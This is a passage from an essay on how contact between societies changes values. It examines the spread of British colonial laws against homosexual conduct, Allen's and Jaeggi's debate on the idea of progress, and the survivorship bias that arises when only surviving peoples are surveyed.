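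The patrols had rifles and sometimes used them, so the peace was partly coerced. Still, there were few officers, and many groups gave up fighting faster than the patrols could have forced them to. Fighting returned to parts of the highlands in the 1970s, which suggests that conduct had changed more than values. We can be fairly confident that the peace was a gain by the highlanders' own earlier standards, but much less confident that they came to value peace more than before.

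### The laws that Britain exported

Contact has also spread values that many people now reject, including in the country those values came from. Section 377 of the criminal code that the British introduced in India in 1860 punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life in prison. Colonial officials, who often had little legal training, copied this code or a later one from Queensland in much of Asia and Africa. France had dropped its sodomy law in 1791 and mostly did not introduce one in its colonies.

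Han and O'Mahoney (2014), in *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality*, tested the connection between British colonial rule and laws against homosexual conduct, using data on 185 countries up to 2010. Almost 70% of the countries with a legal system of British origin had such a law, compared with about 24% of the rest. The difference remained large after they controlled for religion, wealth, inequality and democracy. Under one classification of colonies, 30 former colonies had such laws, of which Britain had ruled 27, Portugal two and the Netherlands one.

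Han and O'Mahoney also tested the stronger claim that British rule made these laws harder to repeal. Among countries that repealed theirs after independence, former British colonies took about 75 years on average, former Spanish colonies 94 and former French colonies 29. Among countries that still had such a law in 1945 and later repealed it, former British colonies took 48 years from 1945 and former Spanish colonies 47. Han and O'Mahoney call the evidence for this claim inconclusive.

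One reason is that these averages leave out every country that still had its law in 2010. Suppose ten colonies became independent in 1960, two repealed the law after 30 years and eight still had it in 2010. The average time to repeal would be 30 years, even though most of the laws had already lasted 50. More former British colonies than any other kind of country still had the law in 2010. But those colonies had been independent for less time than the other countries that kept their laws.

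Han and O'Mahoney studied laws, which can differ from people's values, and didn't measure opinion or how often the laws were enforced. They mention a study which found that people in India became more accepting of homosexuality after a court struck down the ban in 2009, so laws may well influence values. But British law can't be the whole explanation. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 96% of people in each of Ghana and Uganda, both former British colonies, said that society should not accept homosexuality, as did 96% in Senegal, a former French colony. Algeria, Cameroon and Mauritania, also former French colonies, introduced their bans after independence.

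The tests show that a count of countries can be misleading, because dozens have had laws against gay sex but most of them took the rule from the same few pages of legal text. Earlier standards varied. Under the *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Sanskrit code, a high-caste man who had sex with another man had to bathe with his clothes on, while some Muslim jurists in India allowed far harsher penalties. The colonial laws plainly harmed the people they threatened. In 2010 a court in Malawi convicted a couple of "unnatural acts", for which they faced up to 14 years in prison. The process by which these laws spread was also poor, because colonial governments imposed them on people who had no vote.

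Because of the standpoint problem, local support for these laws today is weak evidence of whether they were an improvement, and so is British regret. O'Mahoney and Han recount that the prime minister Theresa May told Commonwealth leaders she deeply regretted the introduction of the laws, but she had grown up while Britain was abandoning its own such laws. The case against the laws rests on what they did to people and how they were introduced. We can be highly confident that they did harm, but we have only low confidence that they changed what people valued.

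### Does talk of progress serve empire?

The British who wrote these codes thought they were improving India. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if the aim is to improve them. The philosopher Amy Allen argues in *The End of Progress* (2016) that this use of the idea of progress was no accident. She is arguing against philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth, who want to criticise modern society without appealing to God or timeless moral truths.

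1. These philosophers justify values such as equal rights and individual autonomy partly by saying that modern Europe arrived at them through a long process of learning.
2. If so, societies without those values have learned less and are at an earlier stage.
3. Colonial rulers used just this ranking to justify governing other peoples for their own good.
4. The ranking still encourages Europeans to think that they have lessons to teach other societies and little to learn from them.
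5. So people who oppose domination should not base their standards on a story of European progress.

Allen separates progress as a goal from progress as a claim about how Europe became what it is. She thinks we can keep the goal without the claim, and she doesn't ask anyone to give up equality or the hope of a better future.

People used the claim that European values were an improvement to excuse terrible things under empire. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to distrust the people who made it. Colonial rulers benefited from ranking their own values above those of the people they ruled, and they seldom asked those people for their view.

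The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi defends a different idea of progress in *Progress and Regression*, which appeared in German in 2023. For her, societies progress when people learn from experience in dealing with problems, and regress when that learning is blocked. She doesn't think history has a destination or that all societies follow the same path. On a view like this, we can say Britain learned something when it began to repeal its own ban on homosexual conduct in 1967 without saying it was ahead of India in general.

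Section 377 shows why an overall ranking of cultures can be uninformative or misleading about how they compare on a particular question. Britain in 1860 considered itself far more advanced than the countries it governed, and it had abolished slavery in most of its empire before many other states did. But its law on men who had sex with men was worse than some of the customs it replaced.

Allen could reply that the choice of topics may bring the ranking back. If we compare societies on voting, science and women's education, but never on how they treat old people or strangers, Europe will keep coming out ahead. This warning is fair, and we can address it by letting people from both societies choose what to compare. Allen also allows judgements of improvement on particular matters, as long as the people making them admit they are using their own standards. She and Jaeggi still seem to disagree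 about whether we can recognise a problem as solved without relying on a standard that came from Europe. We probably can in the case of the Auyana man who can eat without looking over his shoulder, but it is much harder when we judge the worth of individual autonomy.

### Societies that nobody can ask

Han and O'Mahoney's averages left out the countries that had not repealed their laws. A survey of peoples who lived through contact similarly leaves out those who no longer exist as peoples.

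Suppose ten societies go through a great change. Three lose their values and merge into neighbouring societies. A century later, a researcher surveys the seven that remain, finds that none reports a collapse, and concludes that human values are robust.

We can judge the strength of the survey's evidence by comparing two hypotheses. Suppose each society's values have a 30% chance of collapsing if values are fragile, and a 5% chance if they are robust. The strength of seven reports of "no collapse" as evidence for robustness then depends on what happens to the societies whose values do collapse.

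| Societies whose values collapse | Chance of seven "no collapse" reports if values are fragile | Chance if values are robust | Support for "robust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All remain, and the researcher can ask them | 8% | 70% | 8.5 to 1 |
| One in ten remains | 75% | 96% | 1.3 to 1 |
| None remains | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, the researcher would hear the same thing whether values were fragile or robust, so the survey is no evidence either way. Asking seventy survivors instead of seven wouldn't help. But if she learned that there had once been ten societies and that three had collapsed, this would favour fragility by about 25 to 1, because that outcome has a 27% chance if values are fragile and about a 1% chance if they are robust.

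Australia had more than 250 languages in 1788, and children now learn only about a dozen of them as a first language. Groups like the one at Edward River, where people kept their language and their myths, may therefore be unusual. These figures don't measure how many cultures collapsed, however, because a people can lose its language and keep many of its values.

Societies also disappear for reasons unrelated to fragile values. The invaders who killed or enslaved the Moriori would have done so however firmly the Moriori held to peace. We therefore need to know whether a people's values failed before it was absorbed, or whether the people died or lost the power to live by those values.

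Records from before absorption are the most useful evidence for this. John Taylor could check Sharp's prediction only because Sharp had written down in the 1930s which clan owned which totem. Without those notes, he would have found it much harder to tell an old myth from a recent invention.

Testimony from displaced people can tell us what the loss was like, and sometimes it comes from a society that has since vanished. Shanawdithit, the last known member of the Beothuk of Newfoundland, drew pictures of her people's life and final years for the settler William Cormack before she died in 1829. But she was one young woman who had grown up while her people were starving, so she could say little about what the Beothuk had valued a century earlier.

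Outside observers can record what people had no chance to write down themselves, but they often have something to gain. The friar Bernardino de Sahagún wrote an account of a meeting in 1524 between Franciscan missionaries and Aztec leaders, in which the leaders ask to be allowed to die because their gods are dead. He wrote it forty years after the meeting, and his order had come to Mexico to replace those gods, so the speech may not be the leaders' own testimony of a value collapse. Even Sharp, who had no such mission, overestimated the collapse he described. An observer's report is most useful when someone goes back a generation later, as Taylor did, and asks the people it describes.
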